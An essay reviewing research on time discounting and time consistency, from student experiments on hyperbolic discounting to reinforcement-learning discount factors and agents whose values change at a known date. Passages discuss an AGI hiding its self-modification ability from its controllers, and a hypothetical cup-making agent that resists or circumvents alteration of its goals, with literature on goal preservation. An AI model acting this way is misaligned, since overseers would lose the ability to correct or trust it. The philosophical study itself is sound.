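| All the same | All three | 41 |
| Only A and C the same | Time invariance | 12 |
| Only A and B the same | Stationarity | 25 |
| Only B and C the same | Time consistency | 15 |
| All different | None | 24 |

In total, 56 students (48%) were time-consistent, 66 (56%) were stationary and 53 (45%) were time-invariant. If we ignore differences of a single line, which may not reflect a real change, 60% were time-consistent. In a second experiment, Halevy didn't tell the 59 students in advance that they would choose again. Of these, 42% were time-consistent, 58% were stationary and 47% were time-invariant.

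A hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounter belongs in the row for time invariance alone. Only 12 students were in that row, and three of them were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones, as those theories predict. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 were stationary, so an experiment with only questions A and B would have missed their inconsistency.

Of the 61 students who changed their minds, 37 became more impatient as the payment approached, which isn't significantly different from half. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), an earlier set of studies that also asked people twice, found that shifts towards the sooner reward were as common as shifts towards the later one.

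Halevy suggests that a shortage of cash partly explains this. Twenty-five students chose the immediate payment on every line of list A or list C, and only four of them were time-invariant. A student who can't pay her rent in week 4 will take $100 at once, whatever she said in week 0. Her answer has changed because her bank balance has changed, and her terminal values may be unchanged. Some of the 15 students who were consistent without being stationary may have distrusted the experimenter at first but expected to trust him by week 4.

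*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports a field experiment in Nigeria that supports the lack-of-cash explanation. In the experiment, 240 people from farming households divided ten vouchers between an earlier date and a date one month later. They did this for payments starting the next day and for payments starting in two months, and two months later they could revise their division. About 43% violated time consistency, but only 24% violated both time consistency and stationarity, as a hyperbolic discounter would. Those who violated time consistency alone had less access to informal credit and had lost more wealth between the two rounds than the other participants.

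In *External and internal consistency of choices made in convex time budgets*, Chakraborty, Calford and colleagues (2017) re-examined an influential earlier study that used the same method, in which people divide a budget between two dates. They found that the participants' choices often failed a basic test of coherence, so some of the reversals in Nigeria could be noise. However, 91% of the Nigerian participants never saved fewer vouchers when the return on waiting was better.

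Money is also imperfect for testing time preferences, because people can save or borrow it. Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, used work instead. Participants had to transcribe Greek letters on one of several days, and the amount of work depended on the day they chose. Of the 82 people who finished, 50 were time-consistent in every test. Time invariance requires people to make the same choice when they are offered the same trade-off a day later, and they did so 79% of the time.

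These figures probably overstate how consistent the participants were. Of the 50, 29 always chose to work on the first day available, and a person who always does that can't fail the test. Participants chose "today" in 52% of the cases in which waiting would have shortened the task. Earlier experiments with the same task had found a tendency to put it off, so whether people prefer to work early or late seems to depend on details of the experiment.

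In more recent work, researchers don't always ask people twice. *I Choose For You* (2026) reports an experiment from March 2025 in which 267 Americans chose, among other things, between payments today and payments in seven days. The paper recommends a repeated design like Halevy's for future research.

### An agent that cannot trust its later self

Miller and Yampolskiy discuss what a hyperbolic discounter should do if it understands its own preferences. They consider the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In their example, the agent weights a reward n days away by 1/(1 + n). On Monday, it would rather have 30 on Wednesday than 16 on Tuesday, because the weighted values are 10 and 8. But it also knows that on Tuesday it will take the 16, because the values will then be 15 and 16.

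An agent that doesn't foresee this will make plans and abandon them, like a person who always intends to clean his room tomorrow. If it does foresee this, it won't assume that its later self will cooperate. A person who expects to put off the cleaning again might clean half the room today, or promise his roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night.

Lattimore and Hutter treat the problem as a game between the agent's selves on different days. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 on day 1 and nothing afterwards. Otherwise it gets 1 on day 1, and its day-2 self chooses between getting 3 on day 2 and getting 1 on day 2 and 3 on day 3. The day-1 self weights the three days by 2, 1 and 2, so it values these plans at 8, 5 and 9. It prefers the third plan, but the day-2 self weights days 2 and 3 by 3 and 1 and would choose 3 at once (9 against 6). The day-1 self can therefore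 expect only 5 if it waits, and should take the 4, which it values at 8.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that their agents always have a plan that the self on any given day would not want to depart from if the selves on all other days followed it. But there may be several such plans with different payoffs, which Lattimore and Hutter regard as another reason to choose consistent weights.

Miller and Yampolskiy say that an agent with this problem is not irrational, at least by economists' usual definition. At each moment its preferences are complete and transitive, and it does what it most prefers. It disagrees with its later self, but two people can disagree without either being irrational. Critics answer that a single agent should be able to carry out a plan over several days, and that a trader could profit from its predictable changes of mind.

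Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This is doubtful because it assumes that the agent's weights would depend on delay. Most functions of delay are inconsistent, but every fixed weighting of dates is consistent. Even if the weights did depend on delay, counting the possible functions of each kind wouldn't show how likely each kind is to emerge.

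An agent that can rewrite its own utility function could also replace the weights 1/(1 + n) with 1/(1 + n + m), where m is the time since the change, as Miller and Yampolskiy suggest. If the agent does this on Monday, then on Tuesday m = 1. The 16 is then worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, as on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30.

The repair works because n + m is the number of days from the change to the reward. As time passes, n falls and m rises by the same amount, so the weight for any given date stays the same. The agent used to care about delay, but now it gives each date a fixed weight, based on the number of days since the Monday when it changed itself. If it wants the rewards for their own sake, it has acquired time-indexed terminal values by making itself consistent.

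Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make this repair. Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function, or it may dislike such changes. It may prefer to hide the ability from the people who control it, or think that even a brief delay would lose too much. It could also bind its later self in other ways, such as leaving that self so poorly informed that its best option is to follow the old plan.

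Their last reason comes from relativity. Clocks moving at different speeds measure different amounts of elapsed time, so a copy of the agent that returned from a very fast journey would have a smaller m and might choose differently from the original. Before the repair, the agent needed to know only how far off each reward was. Afterwards it also needs to know how long ago it changed itself, so it has the same reason to protect its clock as the agent that makes cups and later paperclips.

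## Whether discounting is a terminal value or a by-product

Consistency limits which weights an agent can keep to, but it doesn't explain why an agent would give later outcomes less weight. A woman who would rather have £100 today than £104 in a year may not be impatient. If her bank pays 5% interest, £100 today will be £105 by then. She may also worry that whoever promised her the £104 will go bankrupt.

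We can test whether an agent values getting things sooner for its own sake by removing her other reasons for wanting a reward early. Suppose the reward is an hour of music, which she can't save or lend. She can choose between two dates, is certain to get the music on the one she chooses, would enjoy it equally on either, and can foresee everything that would follow from each choice. If she still wants it sooner, and for no further purpose, discounting is one of her terminal values. If she no longer cares when she hears it, her discounting was a by-product of interest rates, risk or ignorance.

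Nobody can remove every risk from a real person's life, so this is mostly a thought experiment. But we can work out how each risk would affect the choices of an agent that didn't discount, and compare those choices with the ones real agents make.

### Known and unknown risks

Suppose a squirrel buries a nut, and each day there is a 10% chance that another animal finds it. The nut is still there after n days with probability 0.9ⁿ. If the squirrel would enjoy it equally on any day, a nut worth 1 today is worth 0.9 tomorrow and 0.35 in ten days. These are the weights of an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9. In continuous time, a constant hazard rate λ, meaning the chance of loss per unit of time, gives the weight e^(−λt). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same reasoning to lenders, who should charge an interest rate that matches the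 borrower's risk of default.

A squirrel rarely knows the risk. Suppose it thinks the daily risk is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. The nut then has a (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 chance of surviving one day, so the first day of waiting reduces its value by 30%. The chance of surviving is 0.175 for ten days and 0.157 for eleven, so the eleventh day reduces the value by only about 10%, because a nut that survives ten days was almost certainly facing the lower risk.

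In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that this kind of uncertainty can produce exactly hyperbolic weights. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that the probability density of λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). To find the chance that the reward survives until time t, we average e^(−λt) over all possible hazard rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

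The two exponentials combine into e^(−λ(1/k + t)), whose integral is 1/(1/k + t). An agent can therefore have a hyperbolic discount function without minding delay. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou assumes a delayed reward is worth its expected value, which leaves no role for a dislike of waiting.

However, this doesn't explain why an agent would abandon its plans. Take k = 1 and the earlier choice between 100 in ten days and 150 in eleven, in which the agent plans to wait for the 150. Suppose a single risk threatens both rewards, and both are still on offer ten days later. This is evidence that the risk is low, and by Bayes' rule the agent's average estimate of the hazard rate falls from 1 to 1/11 per day. The weight for one more day is then 1/(1 + 1/11) = 0.917, so the 150 is worth 137.5 and the agent still waits. It would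 take the 100 only if it ignored the evidence from those ten days or now faced a new, unfamiliar risk.

Uncertainty about growth is harder to handle than uncertainty about survival. Suppose money either keeps its value or doubles every decade, with equal probability, and we want to know what £100 in five decades is worth today. Averaging the two present values gives (£100 + £3.13)/2, or about £52. But £1 today will grow on average to (£1 + £32)/2 = £16.50, which would make the £100 worth only £100/16.5, or about £6. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the economists Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier reached opposite conclusions in this way. On Weitzman's method the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and on Gollier's it rises. Sozou's result avoids this puzzle because the average of the possible survival probabilities is the agent's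 probability of getting the reward.

### What is left when we subtract the risk

A participant in one forum debate proposed a way to tell from an agent's choices whether its discounting is terminal. The proposal was to work out the discount curve that ageing, mortality and uncertainty would produce in an agent with no terminal discounting, and to treat any deviation from that curve as a sign of terminal discounting.

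For example, suppose a man has a 2% chance of dying each year and weights outcomes n years away by 0.95ⁿ. Mortality explains a factor of 0.98 a year, which leaves a factor of 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, that it doesn't explain. If he moves to a safer town where the risk is 1%, we should expect his overall factor to rise to about 0.96.

The same participant had suggested that such an adjustment is evidence that the discounting is instrumental. Another objected that it shows only that the agent is rational, which seems right. The rise from 0.95 to 0.96 shows that the man responds to the risk of death, but we can't tell from it whether the remaining 3% a year is a terminal value or a response to some risk we forgot to include.

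We also shouldn't treat discounting that is a by-product of risk as a terminal value when the agent can change the risk. If the man discounts because he might die, he has a reason to buy a safer car, since it would make him more likely to live to see later rewards. A model that replaced the risk with a fixed preference for sooner rewards would leave out this reason.

### Do chess programs discount?

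The debate then turned to chess. Weak chess programs look only a few moves ahead, so they accept pieces that an opponent sacrifices as a trap and miss good sacrifices of their own. One participant regarded this as discounting caused by limited computing power, since anything beyond the program's search has no effect on its choice. The other replied that the aim in chess is to win, and that a win in 50 moves counts as much as a win in 5. On this view, how much an agent cares about the future is settled before we ask how far ahead it should look.

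The first participant answered that chess programs do prefer to mate in twenty moves rather than a hundred, and that their values are more complex than "win". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an evaluation function with 8,000 parts.

Limited search can make a program behave as if it discounts, but this effect disappears if we give the program unlimited computing power. Suppose it must choose between a gambit, which wins in 5 moves with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses, and a quiet move, which is certain to win in 50. A weak program whose only goal is to win might choose the gambit, but it would choose the quiet move on a fast enough computer. A program that also discounts by a factor of 0.9 per move values the gambit at 0.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.35 and the quiet move at 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005, so it chooses the gambit however far ahead it searches.

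A chess program's preference for quick mates isn't conclusive evidence of a terminal time preference either. If the program values every certain win equally, it can keep putting off the mate, so its programmers have a practical reason to give shorter wins a slightly higher value.

The second participant also gave an example in which foresight isn't the problem. A man plays go in a coffee shop and plans to do so forever. Each win is worth 1 to him and each loss −1. In an hour he can play one slow game, which he wins 70% of the time, or three quick ones, which he wins 60% of the time. Quick games are better because they earn him an average of 0.6 an hour instead of 0.4. A professional offers lessons that each cost him 50, keep him away from the coffee shop for a week, and turn 1% of his losses into wins.

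Suppose he plays quick games for 60 hours a week. The first lesson will gain him 1.44 a week and costs 86, which is 50 plus the 36 he would have earned that week. If he doesn't discount, he should take the lesson, because a gain that continues forever eventually exceeds any fixed cost. The same argument applies to every later lesson, so he never plays again. If he discounts by a factor of 0.99 a week, the gain from the first lesson is worth 1.44 × 99 = 143, and he should take it. At 0.98 it is worth only 71, so he should keep playing.

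More computing power wouldn't help him, because he can already calculate the value of each option exactly. But the example doesn't show that he cares less about later games. He might adopt a discount factor because he would take lessons forever if he compared options by their undiscounted totals, or because he knows he will die someday.

Not all uncertainty leads to discounting. The same participant imagined that small strokes turn 5% of the player's wins into losses about every six months, and that a new insight turns 10% of his losses into wins about once a year. If these happen exactly on schedule, the player's chance of winning eventually cycles between about 48% and 53%. A win in thirty years is then about as likely as a win in twenty, so the uncertainty gives him no reason to care less about the later one.

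By the end, both participants accepted that an agent could discount for its own sake. The one who had argued from chess said such an agent would be easy to build, but that all of his own discounting seemed instrumental.

### An argument that discounters neglect the future

In *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011), Phil Goetz argued that the distant future adds almost nothing to the total utility an agent counts if it discounts exponentially. A civilisation can't expand faster than light. If a region of space can also hold only a limited amount of utility, an assumption one commenter spelled out, then utility can grow only as fast as the territory does. Goetz modelled the galaxy as a flat disc, so the territory grows roughly as t², where t is time. An exponential discount function eventually shrinks faster than any power of t grows.

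Goetz based his discount rate on investment returns, which he took to double people's money every ten years. The weight for t years from now is then e^(−at), with a = (ln 2)/10 = 0.069. If we ignore the edge of the galaxy and the thinning of stars towards it, the share of all discounted utility that arrives in the first T years is

1 − e^(−aT) × (1 + aT + (aT)²/2)

One commenter, who had found a mistake in Goetz's calculation, used this formula to show that only 3.3% arrives in the first ten years. But 99% arrives within about 120 years. Goetz also assumed that future minds would run as software and experience time a thousand times faster than we do. If they discount by experienced time, 99% arrives within about six weeks. (Light can't reach even the nearest star in six weeks, so the smooth disc is no longer realistic, but this hardly helps the distant future.)

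Goetz suggested that we might therefore not want to hand the universe over to a rational expected-utility maximiser. In *Rationalists don’t care about the future* he admits that this goes against his own utility calculations. But he denies that feeling that one cares about the far future is strong evidence against exponential discounting, because people's reactions to imagined cases often conflict with their calculated utilities.

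Yudkowsky replied that rational agents may care about anything they like. Other commenters said that we derive a utility function from an agent's preferences, not the other way round, so someone who cares about the far future doesn't have the utility function Goetz described. Another doubted that interest rates reflect how much people discount. This last objection is strong, since an agent may follow the market rate without discounting at all.

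Goetz conceded that he had no firm basis for calling an agent irrational if it cared more about the universe in a thousand years than about the universe tomorrow. But he said the agents people actually discuss assign utility to momentary states and then weight those utilities by a function of time. He thought this left three choices: to neglect the future, to discount inconsistently, or to weight every date equally, which he expected would probably end in many deaths.

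A commenter, Carl Shulman, observed that people care more about themselves than about future generations, but not much more about people 100 generations away than about those 101 generations away. An agent could similarly give this century a weight of 1 and every later century a weight of 0.5. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the agent is consistent as long as each century keeps its weight as time passes. Goetz overlooked this option, and his conclusion depends on the assumption that delay alone determines the weights.

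Yudkowsky's reply is as much a defense of terminal discounting as of not discounting. If an agent really cares half as much about each decade as about the one before, it isn't making a mistake by neglecting the far future. How we ought to weigh future people is a separate question.

### What the axioms allow

Rationality may restrict the form of an agent's preferences even if it doesn't determine what the agent should care about. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the value of everything that follows a step by a fixed discount factor γ. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of reasonable preferences that don't fit this pattern.

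An agent walks forever along the side of a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. At each step it can stay on its path or drop to the next one down, but it can't climb back up. It values some of its possible walks as follows:

| Start | Walk | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Stay forever | 100 |
| Middle | Drop at once, then stay low | 80 |
| Middle | Wait one step, then drop | 70 |
| Middle | Stay forever | 0 |
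| High | Drop at once, and again at the next step | 70 |
| High | Wait one step, then drop twice | 60 |
| High | Stay forever | 50 |

No fixed γ fits these preferences. On the middle path, waiting one step and then dropping is worth 70, and dropping at once is worth 80, so with a fixed γ the reward for a step would have to be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path would have to be 60 − 70γ, which is smaller by 10 − 10γ. Collecting a reward at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) times that reward, so staying on the middle path forever would be worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high path forever, whatever γ is, but the agent values it at 50 less.

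Pitis argues that these preferences aren't irrational. They satisfy seven axioms, including the four standard ones for expected utility and a requirement that the agent rank its plans the same way before and after it takes an action. The axioms imply a discount factor that may vary with the state and the action. It can even exceed 1 in some states, provided later outcomes lose their weight in the long run. The example works if a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5. Staying forever is then worth 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and waiting one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. The factor on the middle path is 0.875.

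In this example, the factor changes when the agent moves to another path, even though the delay between steps is the same everywhere. "Rate of impatience" would therefore be an odd name for it.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies the axiom that brings in a discount factor. Let A and B be two possible futures and t a step that could come before either. For some γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on t, the agent must be indifferent between two lotteries:

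- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t followed by A, and otherwise B without t
- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t followed by B, and otherwise A without t

For example, if A is a dinner worth 100, B is a snack worth 20 and t is a day of waiting that halves the value of both, then γ = 0.5. The first lottery is worth (2/3) × 50 + (1/3) × 20 = 40, and the second is worth (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × 100 = 40. In general, the axiom requires that putting t before A and B multiplies the difference in their values by γ. If γ = 1, the agent doesn't mind which of the two futures it has to wait for.

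This axiom and the four standard ones hold together exactly when the value of a future is the reward for its first step plus γ times the value of the rest. The axiom comes close to the test we started with, because each future already includes everything that happens in it, and the risks appear separately as the probabilities in the lotteries. A factor below 1 therefore describes how the agent ranks futures in which we have already specified what arrives and when, not the chance that dinner never arrives. But the axiom doesn't require γ to be below 1, so it permits terminal discounting without requiring it.

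### Two goals with different discount factors

An agent may also have several goals that it discounts differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. If the agent adds up the two goals, its plans are worth:

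- play forever: 1.00
- work forever: 3.00
- play today, then work forever: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20
- play for two days, then work forever: 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four.

No single discount factor can fix this. Suppose two plans for tomorrow onwards are equally good for work but differ by 1 in play. Seen from today, the difference is 0.5, so the combined factor has to be 0.5. If the plans are instead equally good for play but differ by 1 in work, the difference is 0.9, so the combined factor has to be 0.9. Pitis proves more generally that if goals can have different discount factors, no reward on momentary states can combine them consistently and also rate two options equally whenever they are equally good for every goal.

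The solution is to let the agent's goal weights depend on the past. After one day, the agent multiplies its weight for play by 0.5 and its weight for work by 0.9. Working forever from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent sticks to its plan. It needs to remember only one extra number for each goal.

This matters for our main question because those numbers depend only on how many days have passed, so they function as a date. On the first day, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3. On the second day, they are worth 0.25 and 0.27, and working is worth more from then on. The agent started with two goals that mention no date, but it now has something very like the goal "play on the first day, work afterwards". If it wants work and play for their own sake, and its discounting is also terminal, it can be consistent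 only by giving its values a time index.

To stay consistent, the agent must always act on the preferences it had on its first day. Pitis therefore also proposes a compromise in which the agent gradually discounts its past preferences, so that it keeps nearly all the value of its original plan without following that plan forever.

### When the discount factor is only a convenience

Pitis notes that designers of artificial agents have historically used a constant discount factor, γ, for practical reasons. Without one, receiving 1 at every step forever and receiving 2 at every step forever both give an infinite total, so the totals can't be used to rank them. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. Pitis also notes that the exact value of γ matters a great deal. Raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by over 10%.

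We also can't infer the discount factor γ by watching an agent that always acts optimally. Pitis proves that for every fixed γ of at least 0 and less than 1, some reward function gives the same optimal behaviour and optimal values. On the cliff, the best plan is to reach the low path as quickly as possible. An agent with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 for each step there values the low path at 100, and so does an agent with γ = 0 and a reward of 100. With suitable rewards for the other steps, both walk the same route, although the second ignores everything after the present step. As before, to infer γ we would also have to know how the agent ranks the plans it doesn't choose.

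But once a designer has fixed the rewards, changing the discount factor γ can change the behaviour. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) shows this with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal near a windy cliff. At lower values of γ, the distant goal counts for less relative to the immediate penalty for falling, so the best path is longer and stays further from the edge. Randomly resetting the agent during training made it learn faster without changing the learned behaviour, but adjusting γ didn't speed up learning. A designer who wants only faster learning has reason to be wary of adjusting γ, because doing so may alter the task.

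A discount factor is a convenience if its user would drop it given manageable sums and a fast enough computer. If the factor stands for a risk, it should change when the risk does. It describes what the agent wants for its own sake only if the agent would still prefer sooner outcomes without any risk, growth, ignorance or limits on computation.

By this standard, discounting can be terminal even if it began as a response to danger, just as someone may keep an early bedtime after leaving the early job that led to it. One commenter on Goetz's post mentions the theory that we evolved hyperbolic discounting because it is close to the best policy in typical conditions. If so, the risk has already shaped the preference through natural selection, and an animal may prefer food now to food later for no further reason, even when it knows the later food is safe.

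## Agents whose terminal values change at a known date

An agent's terminal values can change within its lifetime, and sometimes the agent knows the date in advance. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* asks what an agent should do in this position. Its example is a superintelligent agent that wants to make cups but knows that at New Year it will start wanting to make paperclips instead. The question is when the agent will start a paperclip factory.

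### Cups and paperclips

The post doesn't mention any cost of starting early, so we need to add some numbers. Suppose the agent can make 1,000 cups in December and 500 paperclips in January. Preparing the factory in December would cost it 10 cups and yield 100 extra paperclips. To keep things simple, nothing after January counts. The best choice depends on what the agent values, and the story fits at least three different agents:

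| What the agent values | Score if it doesn't prepare | Score if it prepares | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups before New Year, paperclips afterwards | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 990 + 600 = 1,590 | Prepares |
| Cups | 1,000 | 990 | Doesn't prepare |
| Filling its orders, with a point for each item | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 990 + 600 = 1,590 | Prepares |

The agent in the top row has a time-indexed terminal value that never changes. It prepares if it values a January paperclip more than a tenth of a December cup.

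The agent that values only cups has changing values, because somebody will alter them at New Year. In December the extra paperclips are worth nothing to it, so it won't give up any cups for them. It would make 1,000 cups in January if its values stayed the same, so it would give up as many as 999 December cups to prevent the alteration. If it couldn't, it might build a machine that keeps making cups in January.

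The agent in the bottom row wants to do whatever it is told, and knows that an order for paperclips is coming. One participant in the thread argues that this is the only terminal goal anyone should give to a general-purpose factory. This agent behaves like the one with the dated value until the orders change. If the customer asks for spoons in the middle of January, it makes spoons, while the agent with the dated value continues with paperclips. (An agent that cared only about the order in force at the moment of choice wouldn't prepare at all.)

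On 1 January all three agents switch from cups to paperclips. To find out whether an agent's values are about to change, we could ask it in December how much it would give up to keep making cups in January. The agent with the dated value would give up nothing, because it already wants to make paperclips in January.

### Does the example refute the orthogonality thesis?

The writer of the post uses the example to attack the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom (2012), a philosopher, states this thesis, with some caveats, as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The writer's argument is roughly this:

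1. Intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes.
2. The agent knows that from New Year the desired outcome will be as many paperclips as possible.
3. So if it is intelligent, it will start the factory now.
4. But if it is loyal to its present terminal goal, it will wait until New Year.
5. So intelligence can conflict with a terminal goal, which the orthogonality thesis rules out.

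One commenter replies that the word "desired" is mistaken, since nobody desires the paperclips before New Year. The writer answers that the agent doesn't hate paperclips either, and that having some will be better than having none once its goal has changed. The commenter says having some is better only from the agent's future perspective and is irrelevant from its current one.

The commenter seems right. An agent that wants only cups is indifferent to preparing for a change in its values if preparing doesn't affect the number of cups, and has a reason not to prepare if doing so would mean 10 fewer cups. Not preparing doesn't make it less intelligent than an agent that prepares.

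The writer also argues more generally that, because the future is unpredictable, any agent's terminal goal might change before its actions have their effects. On this view, an agent that ignores the risk isn't really intelligent, and one that allows for it isn't really aligned with its goal. But an agent can allow for a change without serving the new goal. The cup-maker does so when it spends resources to prevent the change or builds a machine that will outlast its interest in cups.

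Another participant in the thread sees no conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because whether the agent prepares depends on which goal we give it. All three agents in the table pursue their goals equally well. To refute the thesis, the writer would need a goal that a highly intelligent agent couldn't have, or would give up because of its intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the thesis with David Hume's view that reason alone can never give rise to a passion. On this view, a machine will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and won't conclude that they are pointless.

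Another reply is that the agent itself is irrational. One commenter doubts that an agent whose utility function changes abruptly meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the standard axioms of expected utility. If the agent consistently preferred cups before January and paperclips afterwards, it could work out an exchange rate between them and calculate what to make. Otherwise, the commenter suggests, it might think of itself as two agents. The cup-lover dies at the end of the year, and will sacrifice the paperclip-lover's factory to make more cups before then.

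However, the cup-maker can satisfy these axioms at every moment, as a hyperbolic discounter can. To show that something is wrong with changing values, we need an argument that compares the agent's choices at different times.

### How a trader can exploit changing values

Suppose an agent has a voucher for a drink at noon on Friday. Every morning it would rather the drink be coffee, and every night it would rather it be tea. On Monday morning it holds a tea voucher, and a trader offers to swap it for a coffee voucher if the agent pays 10p. The agent accepts. On Monday night the trader offers to swap back for another 10p, and the agent accepts again. By Thursday night it has made eight swaps, paid 80p, and has a tea voucher, just as it did at the start. On Friday morning it pays another 10p for a coffee voucher.

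Decision theorists call this a money pump. By Thursday night the agent has the same voucher as on Monday morning and 80p less, which is worse according to both its morning values and its night values, even if it got what it wanted each time it paid.

The trader cannot exploit an agent with a single dated value in this way. Such an agent might want coffee at noon and tea in the evening, or coffee on Fridays and tea on all other days. Because it is time-consistent, it ranks the drinks for Friday noon the same way whenever the trader offers a swap, so it pays for one swap at most.

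The trader can exploit a single change of values only once, because the agent never goes back to wanting cups. In December, the cup-maker might sell a large stock of wire for one cup, because wire is useless for making cups. In January, it would pay a high price to get the wire back.

Foresight can also protect an agent whose preferences keep alternating. Suppose the agent knows its own pattern and that the trader will call every morning and night until Friday morning. On Thursday night it realises that if it buys tea, it will swap back to coffee in the morning, so it has no reason to buy tea. The same is true on every earlier night. The agent therefore pays 10p once, for coffee.

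But it loses this protection if the trader might not come back. Suppose each visit has a 10% chance of being the last, and the agent always values the drink it currently prefers at £3 more than the other. On Monday night, a swap to tea has a 10% chance of lasting, which is worth 30p to the agent. The swap costs 10p now, plus an expected 9p for swapping back in the morning. The agent therefore swaps, and by the same calculation it swaps at every later visit, even though it understands what is happening.

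The agent could instead commit itself by paying the café 15p on Monday morning, after buying coffee, to make the voucher non-exchangeable. It would regret this every night but would lose only 25p in total. It could also adopt a rule against swapping twice, but this would work only if it still followed the rule at night, when it would rather have tea.

### Must an agent preserve its goals?

The cup-maker's willingness to sacrifice 999 cups is an example of goal preservation, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists among the instrumental goals that many agents share. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it makes sure that its future versions pursue the same goal. Bostrom's more general instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

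*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains the reasoning with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The agent has to judge the switch by its present goal, so it asks which option will lead to more paperclips, and normally that is keeping the goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents a stronger version of the argument, in which an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function never chooses an action that it foresees would alter that function.

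The cup-maker wants to keep its values only as a means to more cups, so it would sometimes accept a change to them. If somebody promised to make 5,000 cups in January in return for altering it, it should agree, because it would lose 1,000 cups of its own and gain 5,000. The 2021 paper also describes a case in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip-maker and orders it to change its goal. Changing the goal might then be the best way to get paperclips.

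The cup-maker resists the alteration because it would lead to fewer cups, even though the cup-maker's goal has no clause against being changed. A participant in the forum thread overlooks this in claiming that an agent resists a change only if its terminal goal has the form "X, and in addition prevent this from ever being changed".

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what we can expect of agents whose desires we select at random. He finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards keeping their desires, which supports Bostrom but does not show that they must keep them.

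Agents with several goals raise another difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. The same seems true of goal preservation. A man who wants to write novels and also to be a good father might do better overall if he lost interest in novels.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals at all. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends based on reasons. We can set out their argument like this:

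1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means only to goals it has.
2. As long as the agent has a goal, abandoning it later hasn't yet caused the agent to fail at it.
3. Once the agent has abandoned the goal, it no longer needs to take the means to it.
4. So there is no time at which abandoning a goal makes the agent means-irrational.

Suppose the cup-maker could stop the alteration by giving up one cup, but doesn't. It makes cups as well as it can in December, while it wants them, and makes none in January, when it no longer wants any. The change might still be ends-irrational, if there were good reasons to prefer cups to paperclips. But Southan and colleagues say that defenders of instrumental convergence are concerned with means-rationality, so they can't use this reply.

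Goal preservation can still be useful under this argument. The cup-maker would have had 1,000 more cups if it had kept its goal. The dispute is over whether an agent makes a mistake when it could keep its goal but gives it up.

Critics can say that the cup-maker has made a mistake, and that it makes the mistake when it decides. A woman who wants to catch a train at 7:00 but doesn't set her alarm makes her mistake the night before, whatever she wants at 7:00. The cup-maker still wants January cups in December, and fails to take an easy and necessary step towards getting them. A defender of the timing argument can reply that the woman will wake up still wanting the train, whereas the means the cup-maker lacks in January is the goal itself, so nobody will be disappointed about the cups.

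This reply works only if means-rationality is about avoiding disappointment. The philosopher John Broome's version of the requirement, which *An alternative norm of intention consistency* quotes, doesn't mention disappointment, or any later time. It says roughly that rationality requires you to intend a means now if

- you now intend an end,
- you now believe that the end won't come about without this means, and
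- you now believe that the means won't come about unless you intend it now.

Suppose that on 30 December the cup-maker intends there to be cups in January. It believes there will be none unless it keeps its values, and that it will keep them only if it now intends to. If it doesn't intend to keep them, it violates Broome's requirement on 30 December, whatever it wants in January.

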